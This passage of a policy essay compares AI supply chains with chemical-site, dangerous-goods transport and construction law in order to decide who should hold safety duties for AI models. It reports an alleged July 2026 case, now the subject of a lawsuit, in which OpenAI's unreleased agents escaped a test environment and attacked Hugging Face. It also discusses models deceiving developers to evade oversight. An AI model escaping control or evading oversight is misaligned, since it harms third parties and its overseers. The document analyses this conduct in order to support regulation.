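Cen and colleagues have tried to make the map that these firms lack. They started with 36 companies and research groups that provide AI models, and searched Google month by month for news of each one's deals and partnerships from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract relationships between organisations, such as who supplied or invested in whom, from more than 13,000 public documents.

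The result covers about 9,700 organisations. The researchers dropped those that rarely appeared, along with relationships that were unclear or had ended, which left a network of 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. They checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand. Forty-five were correct in every respect they checked, one had the wrong status, and they could not check the sources for the other four.

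A few companies dominate this network. The best-connected tenth of companies had about 80% of the links between companies. The researchers also calculated how many equally connected companies would produce the same concentration. For links involving models, it was about 28, although 1,204 companies appeared, and for chips and computing power it was about 18, out of 740.

The network also suggests how many organisations are near or beyond the limit of what a firm can see in its supply chain. It shows 852 organisations within two supply links downstream of OpenAI, and 924 downstream of Anthropic. The true numbers must be far higher, because the news seldom covers purchases such as a clinic buying an AI product.

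The study is better evidence that the supply chain has thousands of members than that any particular company dominates it. The search started from 36 model providers, so it was bound to find many links to those 36, and the researchers say this skews their rankings. They also used mostly English sources and could not see private contracts, and a billion-dollar supply deal may count for no more than a small trial.

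A regulator could use such a map to decide whom to question first, but not to identify the duty holder. A link shows that two firms deal with each other and gives little evidence of which one can change or stop a model. The chip company NVIDIA has more links than any other organisation except Google, yet it cannot correct a model that another company has trained on its chips.

### What still happens inside one company's facilities

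There is a good case for keeping a duty tied to facilities, because some of the most serious risks arise before anyone outside the developer uses the model. Training and early testing usually happen on computers that one company controls. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster that needs roughly as much power as a nuclear reactor produces, and presents it as the infrastructure behind Meta's own Muse models. In a case like this, one company is both the developer and the site operator.

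Developers also typically use their most capable model internally for weeks or months before releasing it to the public, with little outside scrutiny, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). For OpenAI's GPT-4, this period was about six months. Models that automate AI research also need wide access to the company's code and computers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that internal use can create unacceptable risks of misuse, security failures, and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

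Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that what happens inside a company affects everyone later, because developers use their best models to help build the next ones. They also point out that some AI rules exempt "research" and regulate "deployment", so a company could avoid regulation by describing its everyday internal use of a model as research. A site-based duty might close this gap, since a chemical operator can't avoid its duty this way if the dangerous substances are on its site.

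A duty tied to one site would cover nearly all of the risk from unreleased models, including theft of the weights and escapes during testing. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's unreleased models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. One company controlled the place where the incident started, even though the harm happened elsewhere. The duty would also cover testing before release, which is the best opportunity to find dangerous abilities because the developer can still decide not to release a model that fails.

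A duty on the developer's facilities would cover very little of the risk that comes from how people adapt and use a model. The developer could not have tested the Leeds firm's dosing system before releasing the model, because the system did not exist yet. The percentage of the total risk that the duty covers is hard to estimate, because it depends on which harms are most likely and how bad they would be. Someone who worries mainly about catastrophes from the most capable models could reasonably think the share is large, but it should seem small to anyone more concerned with wrong doses and unfair benefit decisions.

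Even where a duty tied to one site works for AI, the location matters less than it does for a refinery. A developer could move its training from Wisconsin to Atlanta and produce the same model, so an inspector would mainly need to know which company makes the decisions.

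## Can the developing company take the place of the site?

Entity-based regulation attaches duties to a company because of what it is and does as a whole. A developer would keep its duties wherever it trained its models. American law already regulates many banks and insurers this way. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) want lawmakers to do the same with companies that build the most capable AI models of the day.

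### Why regulate the company?

Any such law needs a test for which companies it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

The best-known alternative, California's SB 1047, would have used the model as the trigger and measured it mainly by the computation used in training. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Counting the computation is also difficult, because a regulator has to decide whether to include, for example, failed training runs or generating artificial training data.

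Some dangers concern the company as a whole rather than any one model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the safety systems. The paper also describes a hypothetical developer with two models, a capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that does. Both models might pass a rule applied to each one separately, even though they could be dangerous together.

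Rules about how people use AI would not catch these problems either. If a model learns to deceive during training, a bank or hospital that uses it has little chance of noticing. Use-based rules can also apply very widely. Under HB 1709, a Texas bill of 2025, a small business might have needed a risk plan just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advert. This argument against use-based rules is convincing for deception and weapons, but much less so for a wrong drug dose, where the hospital knows things that the developer does not. Ball and Ramakrishnan, however, limit their proposal to the new risks of frontier models.

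Regulators approve drugs one by one because a drug that has left the factory seldom becomes riskier through anything its maker does next. A failure inside a bank, however, can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. A hosted model resembles the bank's product, since its safety depends on what the host does every day.

The paper describes a range of possible duties for the company but does not choose among them. The lightest would require it to disclose at regular intervals any dangerous abilities it had found, which avoids arguments about when a modified model counts as a new one. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with licences and continuous inspection.

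### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 uses both kinds of trigger. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, which are basic arithmetic steps usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The company is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions.

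| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Registration | None | Large developers must file a statement naming their main owners |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

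Both laws require a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about the model and report critical safety incidents, but only large developers face penalties for failing to do so.

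Both laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer can use a new model internally for months without publishing a report on it. The developer's framework must still cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. These rules partly close the gap that Kwon and Casper found in laws that regulate only deployment, though the public cannot see the summaries.

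These duties are much weaker than the Seveso duty to take all necessary measures. An AI developer writes its own framework, and SB 53 gives nobody the power to stop a training run. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published in 2026 by the American advocacy group ARI, objected that no law required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. California's maximum penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just large enough to be covered.

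SB 53 penalises a large developer for a materially false statement about whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. This rule might apply to a document like Total's safety report for Buncefield, which described a procedure that did not exist.

New York is preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. The state opened a registration portal in November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and a week later its Attorney General announced an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Chip Dispatch article adds that a third state law, Illinois's SB 315, starts in 2027.

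### The bills in Congress

Congress has passed no equivalent. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious proposals as of early December: the MONITOR Act, a revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act goes furthest because it would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.

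None of the three would override stronger state laws, though earlier drafts would have. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a June draft, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that also included a duty of care for AI firms.

The executive branch is already acting without a new statute. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes the Trump administration as regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. American policy therefore currently targets both companies, through the demand for auditors, and individual models, through the blocked releases.

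### The attack on Hugging Face

AI agents running on experimental models broke out of OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is against two companies, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and 100 unnamed defendants. According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, the case is based on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the public at large, and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The Attorney General wants a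 judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and to give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

In a complaint on which no court has yet ruled, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, after leaving out or removing safeguards that it builds into its released models. The attack allegedly involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and by the company's own account it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it withheld information from the state's investigators.

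OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone quotes him as saying that the company takes misalignment seriously and has cooperated with the Attorney General's office. He said that since July it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals.

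The duty holder was easy to name here, even though the harm happened on another company's computers, because OpenAI had developed the models, chosen the test and controlled the agents' working environment. It made no difference which data centre the test ran in, and nobody had to trace a chain of suppliers.

But the case was unusually simple, because the models had never left the company, OpenAI had announced the incident itself, and it was within California's legal reach. Even so, the complaint treats the two OpenAI companies as one defendant. If they later disagree over which of them ran the tests, a court may face a dispute like the one between Total and HOSL. Having a clear duty holder also did not ensure that someone was monitoring the hazard. If OpenAI did learn of the attack from its victim, it had control of the hazard but did not know until then that it needed to act.

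The incident also exposes a weakness in SB 53's reporting rule. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack apparently injured nobody. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. OpenAI might have had to report under another category, for models that deceive their developer to evade its controls. But that category excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it, and the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company could therefore argue that it did not have to report a multi-day attack on another firm.

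A licence that a developer needs only before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would not by itself have covered these models either. The Attorney General could use older laws because SB 53 leaves other legal duties in force, much as British prosecutors could use the Health and Safety at Work Act against Total.

### Small firms with capable models

A law aimed at a few large companies will miss a dangerous model from a small one. California's legislature accepted this, stating in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require another law. According to a State Assembly committee analysis, legislators had also narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the computing threshold, and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered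 developer. The state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes each year.

The choice between revenue and spending as the test also matters. Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion from investors, spends half of it on training and sells almost nothing. It would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test, but under SB 53 it would be a smaller frontier developer, so it would not have to publish a framework and would face no penalty for failing to report an incident. Revenue indicates little about how dangerous a model is. It is a better indicator of whether a company can afford a compliance department, but this start-up could pay for one with its investors' money.

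A computing threshold works best when bigger training runs are the main source of new abilities. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators can then track the chips and energy a developer needs. If abilities come increasingly from other methods, regulators will be able to identify fewer of the capable firms this way. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to order a federal definition based on capabilities instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, because a developer that found one would come under the law. Government testing could reduce that problem, but the government would first need to know which small firms to test.

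Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for what to do if dangerous abilities spread to many firms. They consider restricting who may possess powerful models, but think this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure against attack, a precaution that can be taken without identifying the developer.

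### Spin-offs and shell companies

A company might try to avoid the duty by splitting itself up. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to fail because courts already know how to disregard artificial company structures and so few firms are at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. Both state laws add up the revenue of companies under common control, so a subsidiary with no sales still counts as large if its parent does.

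In California, companies might avoid the computing threshold by dividing the training between them. Suppose one company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and a sister company continues the training with another 5 × 10^25. The finished model exceeds the threshold, but each company could argue that it is not a frontier developer because it did not use that much computation itself. New York's law makes this argument harder because its definition of "person" includes a group of people or companies acting in concert.

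A genuine sale is harder to deal with than a sham. If a large developer sold a model to an unrelated company with little revenue, the buyer would not be a large frontier developer, and it might not be a frontier developer at all because it had trained nothing. The seller would still be the company that trained the model but could no longer correct or withdraw it. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a large developer to renew its registration when ownership of a frontier model changes. That should alert the regulator to the sale, but it does not give the buyer the seller's duties.

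### After the model has left the company

A model can pass to someone else through theft. Both state laws require a large developer's framework to cover the security of unreleased weights, but they count the theft of those weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, or in harm from a catastrophic risk. The developer might therefore have no duty under either law to report a theft to the state until someone had used the stolen copy to hurt people.

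A developer that deliberately releases a model must still report critical safety incidents involving its models, though it may never hear of one if someone else runs the model. New York's law also lets a large developer argue that another party was responsible for any harm, which may well be true when a stranger has changed the model. Making this argument does not remove the developer's duties to publish and report, but the law does not give the other party a duty to prevent harm.

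Ball and Ramakrishnan's comparison with banks fits downloaded models badly. A downloaded model is more like a drug that has left the factory, because the developer's later conduct has little effect on it.

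## How does the law assign duties when dangerous goods move between firms?

A duty on the developing company becomes much weaker once a model leaves that company. Chemicals also leave their makers, and lawmakers have had decades to work out who should do what during transport. Seveso law stops covering petrol when a tanker drives out of the depot. In Europe, a 1957 treaty known as ADR then applies. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) revises it every two years, and the current edition, UNECE's *Agreement concerning the international carriage of dangerous goods by road* (2024), has applied since 1 January 2025.

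ADR places duties on every firm that handles the goods, rather than on a single operator, and sets out what each firm must check before passing them on.

### One general duty and many specific ones

Chapter 1.4 of ADR begins by requiring every participant to take appropriate measures against foreseeable dangers, to avoid damage or injury and limit the effects of any accident. If there is an immediate risk to the public, participants must alert the emergency services and give them the information they need.

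The chapter then sets out duties for each role. The three main participants are the consignor, which sends the goods, the carrier, which transports them, and the consignee, which receives them. Packers, loaders, unloaders and fillers (who fill tanks) also have duties. Guillet (2025), in *What are the responsibilities of the various parties involved in ADR?*, counts eight roles, including the operator of the tank or other equipment. A firm that has several of these roles owes the duties of each.

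The list of duties has changed. The unloader's duties first appeared in the 2011 edition, according to HSE's *Consignment procedures*. Consignors once had to give drivers their safety instructions, but carriers must now do this (Eurobitume, *ADR Regulations for drivers*). Since the 2025 edition, consignors of refrigerated liquefied gas must also make sure that someone works out the tank's actual holding time, which is how long the gas can warm up before the pressure gets too high (Conrad, 2024).

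Duties can overlap, so an inspector may find that several firms have broken the same rule. HSE advises inspectors to ask "who was best placed to ensure compliance with the relevant provision". This is close to asking who had the control and the knowledge, but HSE asks it about each precaution rather than about the whole hazard.

### A drum of acetone

Suppose a chemical company in Antwerp sells 40 drums of acetone, a solvent, to a paint maker in Lyon. The load is too big for ADR's small-quantity exemptions. One of the drums would go through these steps.

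1. **Classification.** The chemical company is the consignor and must make sure that the acetone is correctly classified. ADR generally treats a liquid as flammable if its vapour can catch fire at 60°C or below, and acetone's can do so at about −20°C. The company finds acetone in ADR's list of dangerous goods, where it has the number UN 1090. The same row of the list gives the rules for packaging and labels.
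2. **Packing.** The packer chooses a type of drum approved for acetone, closes it properly, and adds the UN number and a flame label.
3. **Documentation.** The consignor gives the carrier a transport document. It must contain the UN number, name, class, quantity and type of package, along with the names and addresses of the consignor and consignee. ADR fixes the order of the main details, which helps a driver or firefighter who cannot read the language.
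4. **Loading.** The loader checks the drum for damage, must not hand it over if it leaks, and secures it so that it cannot move.
5. **Carriage.** The carrier checks that the document is complete and that the lorry has the right markings and equipment. It looks for leaks and other obvious defects but does not open the drum to test the liquid.
6. **Unloading.** The unloader compares the document with the label on the drum and checks again for damage. The paint maker must not delay accepting the drum without a compelling reason.

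If the carrier notices a breach of the rules before setting off, it must not move the drum until somebody has fixed the problem. If it notices a dangerous breach during the journey, it must stop as soon as it safely can.

### When may a firm trust the one before it?

ADR lets participants rely on some of the information they get from each other. A consignor that uses an outside packer may rely on the packer's information about the packaging, and the carrier may rely on what others tell it about the classification of the goods. Without this right, each firm on the route would have to open and test the drum, which would be slow and dangerous.

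The right does not excuse a firm from reading what it receives. Under the parallel rules for rail, UIC (2025) tells the first carrier to compare the transport document with the official list of dangerous goods. On British roads, HSE considers that a carrier that travels with faulty documents has, on the face of it, committed an offence, even though the consignor was responsible for supplying them. HSE also acknowledges that a trained driver may spot the fault and still be under pressure to leave.

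Another treaty, on contracts for road haulage, gives the sender a reason to put its warnings in writing. Article 22, reproduced in i-law's *CMR*, requires the sender to tell the carrier the exact nature of the danger. If the warning is missing from the consignment note, the sender or consignee must prove by other means that the carrier knew about the danger.

Middlemen can weaken the system. According to a UNECE paper (2001), forwarding agents often named themselves as the sender, and the ADR documents with their shipments were very often below standard. Transport's Friend's *Carriage of Dangerous Goods* explains that ADR addresses this by requiring anyone who has goods sent on their behalf to tell the consignor in writing if the goods are dangerous.

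### ValuJet 592: a false label

On 11 May 1996, a passenger jet flown by the American airline ValuJet crashed in the Everglades about ten minutes after leaving Miami, killing all 110 people on board. A fire in its cargo of chemical oxygen generators caused the crash. These canisters supply passengers' masks in an emergency, and the reaction that makes the oxygen also produces intense heat.

The generators had expired but were not used up when SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, handed them over to ValuJet. According to AVweb's *Close-Up*, SabreTech's crews had not fitted the required safety caps, and a stock clerk labelled the generators "empty" without understanding the danger. They travelled as company material, in cardboard boxes, in the same compartment as tyres. The compartment was designed to smother a fire by limiting its air supply, which could not work when the cargo produced oxygen.

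The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found three probable causes. One, reproduced in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas DC-9-32 N904VJ, Saturday 11 May 1996*, was SabreTech's failure to "properly prepare, package, identify, and track" the generators. Another was ValuJet's failure to oversee its contractor. The third, as BTW Media summarises it, was that the Federal Aviation Administration had not required smoke detection and fire suppression in such compartments.

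ValuJet was not allowed to carry any hazardous materials. Aerossurance's *ValuJet Flight 592* quotes the NTSB's conclusion that SabreTech might not have mishandled the generators if ValuJet had made sure its staff knew this and could recognise such materials.

When the law lets a firm rely on the sender, safety depends on the sender's ability to classify the goods correctly. A loader can see that a drum is leaking, but has little reason to doubt a box marked "empty". A smoke detector would have worked regardless of how the box was labeled. In a letter recommending changes after the crash, the NTSB concluded that a smoke or fire warning would have alerted the pilots sooner and given them more time to land.

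### MSC Flaminia: a warning in the wrong document

The container ship MSC Flaminia left New Orleans for Antwerp on 1 July 2012 carrying three tanks of divinylbenzene, a chemical used in water purification. If divinylbenzene gets too warm, its molecules link together, releasing heat that speeds up the reaction. On 14 July vapour from the tanks exploded in mid-Atlantic. *UK Court Upholds Decision Against MSC Stemming from 2012 MSC Flaminia Fire* (Schuler, 2023) reports that three crew members died and hundreds of containers were lost.

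The manufacturer, Deltech, knew about the danger. Two of its overseas shipments had started to react in 2006, and it had since made a practice of shipping from the New York area in summer, because the port was cooler and the voyage shorter. In 2012 it departed from this practice and shipped from New Orleans. The tanks were filled early and stood on the dock for about ten days in direct sun, with temperatures reaching 36°C. On the ship they were next to heated containers of another chemical and close to heated fuel tanks.

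Deltech had hired Stolt, a shipping company, to arrange the voyage, and Stolt booked space with the carrier, MSC. Several documents included a warning about the heat, but the one MSC used to plan its cargo did not. The details come from *In re M/V MSC Flaminia* (2023), a judgment of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit.

| Document | Who received it | Warning about heat | What happened |
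|---|---|---|---|
| Booking request | Stolt | Keep away from heat; do not ship above 27°C | Stolt did not ask MSC for special stowage |
| Safety data sheet | Stolt, the trucking firm and the terminal | Detailed, including the risk of explosion | Stolt left the warnings out of its database; the terminal filed the sheet away |
| Bill of lading instructions | MSC | Do not stow near heat sources | MSC omitted the warning from the contract it drafted, and Stolt's agent did not notice |
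| Dangerous goods declaration | MSC | None | MSC relied on it to plan the stowage |

The declaration was accurate but limited. It gave the chemical's UN number and put the chemical in Class 9, for miscellaneous and environmentally hazardous substances. The international code for dangerous goods at sea did not require ships to keep cargo with that number away from anything else.

In 2018 the trial court held Deltech 55% and Stolt 45% responsible for the losses, and cleared the ship's owner, its operator and MSC. These percentages divide the compensation rather than a duty to prevent harm, but they depended on who should have warned whom. In 2023 the Second Circuit reversed part of the decision, holding that Deltech and Stolt were not strictly liable (liable without negligence) because MSC already knew in general that the chemical was sensitive to heat. But it agreed that they had negligently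 failed to warn MSC about these particular tanks, which had been in the sun for days. Under the shipping contract, they also had to reimburse the owner, the operator and MSC. Stolt's parent company set aside $155 million, according to The Maritime Executive.

The judges disagreed about MSC. American regulations let a carrier rely on the sender's information unless it knows, or reasonably should know, that the information is wrong. The majority decided that MSC could rely on the declaration because carriers handle many kinds of cargo quickly and cannot compare every document with every other. It also thought the instructions with the heat warning, which reached MSC on 25 June, came too late. Judge Menashi dissented. He thought MSC had read the warning, because it used those instructions to draft the contract, and could at least have telephoned to ask about it.

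The dissent is persuasive on this point, because MSC did not draw up its stowage plan until 28 June, a date the majority also gives in a footnote. But the tanks had been in the sun for several days by then, and Menashi argued only that a cooler place on the ship might have prevented the explosion.

Although MSC was cleared of negligence, Schuler reports that English courts upheld its liability for about $200 million in a separate dispute with the ship's owner.

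### Treating an AI model as a consignment

Lawmakers could apply the same scheme to AI by treating every transfer of a model's weights, or of access to it, as a consignment. Whoever passes the model on would be the consignor. Instead of classifying goods, it would have to test the model for dangerous abilities and known faults, then record the results in a document that goes with the model. The EU AI Act already requires some documentation of this kind. A host or repository would be the carrier. It would check that the document was complete, that the file matched it, and that nothing was obviously wrong, and would refuse the model if any check failed.

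In the earlier example, four people in Leeds fine-tuned a foreign developer's model to suggest drug doses. The developer would state in its document that the model tends to invent missing numbers. Because the Leeds firm changed the model, it would become a consignor too. It would have to test the new version and state in its own document that nearly all its data came from adults. The London host would check that both documents were there, but would not have to judge any doses. The hospital would then learn the two facts it lacked, and could insist on a pharmacist's check whenever a child's weight was left blank.

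The Leeds firm still could not afford a trial with children. But a consignor may not send goods that nobody has classified, so the firm could supply the system only for adults until someone paid for the trial. This rule has an advantage over a general duty to be careful, under which a small firm might argue that the trial was more than it could reasonably do.

The Flaminia case suggests that such a law should name one document for safety warnings, so that a developer cannot mention a fault in a research paper and leave it out of what customers read. It also suggests that the document should cover the particular copy and not just the type of model. A model's name does not show how someone has fine-tuned it, just as knowing that divinylbenzene is sensitive to heat was not enough to show that the tanks on the Flaminia had been overheated. Lawmakers could also borrow the haulage treaty's rule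 on proof, so that a developer that left out a known fault would have to prove that its customer already knew about it.

A host should probably have a narrower right to rely on the sender than MSC had, because MSC could not open every tank, while a host can run and test the model and use software to compare the documents. The host can also keep monitoring for trouble after the first check, as a smoke detector would have done on the ValuJet flight. A repository has less opportunity to notice a fault, but it could still test a file before publishing it if it paid for the computing power.

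### Where the comparison fails

AI has no equivalent of UN 1090, the transport code for acetone. Two laboratories that measure acetone's flash point will get nearly the same answer, and everyone in the chain knows what precautions follow from it. The result of testing an AI model for dangerous abilities can depend on how hard the testers try and what tools they give the model, and no agreed table sets out which precautions each result requires. Most models today would fall into something like Class 9, the miscellaneous category that gave MSC no warning of heat. The danger can also grow after the tests, as users find better ways to get results from the same model. Giving test results an expiry date, similar to the holding time for refrigerated gas, would partly address this.

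Copying causes a different problem. A carrier can stop a drum by stopping its lorry, but a repository cannot recall copies already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can upload it elsewhere under a new name and without the document. A law could make that person a consignor too, but the next repository would need a way to recognise the file, and a simple comparison would fail after even slight changes to the weights.

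A public download also has no identifiable consignee. ADR normally requires the transport document to give the recipient's name and address, but HSE notes that it may state "Delivery Sale" instead when the sender does not know all the customers at the start of the journey. A driver selling heating oil from door to door could use this wording, but would still meet every buyer. The recipients of an open-weight model can stay anonymous, so there is nobody the law can require to check the delivery and no address where the developer could later send a warning.

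A repository could ask people to identify themselves before they download a model. That would give the developer a list of first recipients, but not of the people who get copies from them. The consignment scheme therefore suits a developer that licenses its weights to ten known companies, and it could work for hosted models whose customers have accounts. For weights that anyone can download, the scheme could still require testing and documentation before publication, but there would be nobody to carry out most of the checks that ADR requires after the hand-over.

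## How does the law assign duties when one firm commissions, another designs and others build?

Transport law suits a finished product that passes from firm to firm. Many AI systems are more like buildings, because a customer orders one and several firms design and assemble it. In Great Britain, *The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015* (2015), or CDM 2015, divide the safety duties on a construction project between the firms involved. They apply to nearly all construction work, from a new bridge to the redecoration of an office.

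### The five main roles

| Role | Who holds it | Main duty | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Whoever the project is for | Arrange for the work to run safely, with enough time and money, and give the other firms the information they need | 4 |
| Designer | Any business that prepares or changes a design | Remove foreseeable risks | 9 |
| Principal designer | The designer in control of the stage before building starts | Coordinate safety at that stage and make sure the other designers do their duty | 11, 12 |
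| Contractor | Any business that carries out, manages or controls the building work | Plan, manage and monitor its own work so that it is safe | 15 |
| Principal contractor | The contractor that the client chooses to coordinate the building stage | Write a safety plan for that stage and coordinate the other contractors | 12–14 |

Most of these duties apply only so far as is reasonably practicable. The two principal roles exist only when a project has more than one contractor. One firm can hold several roles. Under regulation 8, a designer or contractor must not accept a job without the necessary skills, and whoever appoints it must take reasonable steps to check that it has them. Everyone with a duty must cooperate with the others.

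According to HSE's *Managing health and safety in construction* (2015), the client matters because it chooses the firms, controls their contracts, and decides how much time and money they get. The client must take reasonable steps to ensure that the principal designer and principal contractor do their jobs, but HSE does not expect most clients to be experts or to manage the work themselves.

When several companies look like the client, HSE suggests asking questions such as who ultimately decides what to build and who appoints the designers and contractors. The companies can agree in writing that one of them is the client. If they do not, all of them may have the client's duties. A similar rule might have helped Total and HOSL, which never settled who was operating their part of the Buncefield depot.

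### Removing a risk at the design stage

Regulation 9 requires a designer to think about the people who will build, maintain and clean the structure, and those who will use it if it is a workplace. The designer must first try to eliminate each foreseeable risk. If that is impossible, the designer must reduce or control the risk and tell the other parties about any risk that remains.

HSE gives the example of air-conditioning equipment on a roof. If the designer moves it to the ground, nobody has to work at height to install or repair it. If it has to stay on the roof, the designer can put it inside a structure or add a barrier around the roof's edge. The designer's duty can protect a repairer who first visits the building decades later.

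Under CDM 2015, anyone who selects a product for a building also counts as a designer. An engineer who chooses a boiler, or a contractor that replaces one type of insulation with another, therefore takes on the designer's duty for that choice. The product's manufacturer is a designer only if it develops a design for a particular structure, so the maker of a standard boiler is not one.

### A client that appoints nobody

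On a project with more than one contractor, regulation 5 requires the client to appoint a principal designer and a principal contractor in writing before building starts. If the client fails to appoint either, it must carry out that role's duties itself.

This rule would be harsh on a family extending its kitchen, so regulation 7 treats homeowners differently. The contractor, or the principal contractor if there are several, normally takes on the client's duties. If the family appoints nobody to the principal roles, the designer and the contractor in control take them on automatically. A small business gets no such relief, even if it knows as little about building as the family does.

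### A design from another country

A British inspector would struggle to enforce a duty against an architect in Milan. Regulation 10 therefore places responsibility for a foreign design on whoever commissioned it, if they are established in Great Britain. If a London property company hires the Milan architect, the company must ensure that the design complies with regulation 9. If a British contractor orders drawings for steel beams from a firm in Poland, the contractor has this duty. If the firm that ordered the design is also abroad, the duty falls on the client.

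The client may be foreign too. HSE treats overseas companies that commission projects in Great Britain as clients, but regulation 10 does not pass the duty to anyone else if such a company ignores it. Because the construction is in Britain, the authorities can still inspect the site and stop the work.

### The health and safety file

Every project with more than one contractor must also have a health and safety file for people who work on the building later. The principal designer starts it before building begins and keeps it up to date. It should record any remaining hazards, the loads that floors can safely carry, and the location of cables and fire-fighting services. HSE advises leaving out contracts and other papers that would not help anyone plan future work.

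The client receives the file at the end of the project and should normally keep it for the lifetime of the building. If the client sells the building, it must give the buyer the file and make sure the buyer knows what the file is for. By then, the firms that designed and built the building may no longer exist.

### Three versions and a lot of paperwork

Great Britain introduced the first CDM regulations in 1994 to carry out an EU directive. *CDM 2015* (Wustemann, 2026) traces the directive to concern that building accidents happened partly because clients and contractors failed to identify risks and tell each other about them. The 1994 version gave the job of coordinating design safety to a "planning supervisor", and the 2007 version gave it to a "CDM co-ordinator", but neither had to be one of the project's designers. The 2015 version created the role of principal designer so that the coordinator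 would be a firm with control over the design stage.

People have complained about paperwork under both the 1994 and 2007 versions of the regulations. HSE's *Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2007*, a study of costs under the 1994 version, found that complying cost no duty holder more than 2% of the project's value, but that bureaucracy was a continuing problem. The 2007 revision was meant to shift attention from documents to planning and management, according to Construction Law's *CDM is money well spent*. But in HSE's pilot evaluation, *Evaluation of Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2007*, some respondents doubted that the revision had reduced bureaucracy, improved the flow of information or led to better checks on competence.

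The main evaluation, HSE's *Evaluation of the construction (design and management) regulations 2007* (2012), was more positive. It reported that design, management and site practices had improved between 2006 and 2010, and that respondents rated the regulations' benefits above their costs. But it also warned that commercial pressures limited compliance.

HSE has reviewed the 2015 regulations twice and recommended keeping them both times. Construction Management's *CDM 2015 ‘remains fit for purpose’, concludes HSE review* reports that the second review found the duty-holder roles had helped firms coordinate safety. Simpler guidance had only a moderately positive effect on compliance, and gaps remained. Wustemann adds that the rate of self-reported construction injuries in Great Britain fell between 2015 and 2025. The regulations may have contributed, but there are no similar British building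 sites without them for comparison.

### Grenfell Tower: who was checking the cladding?

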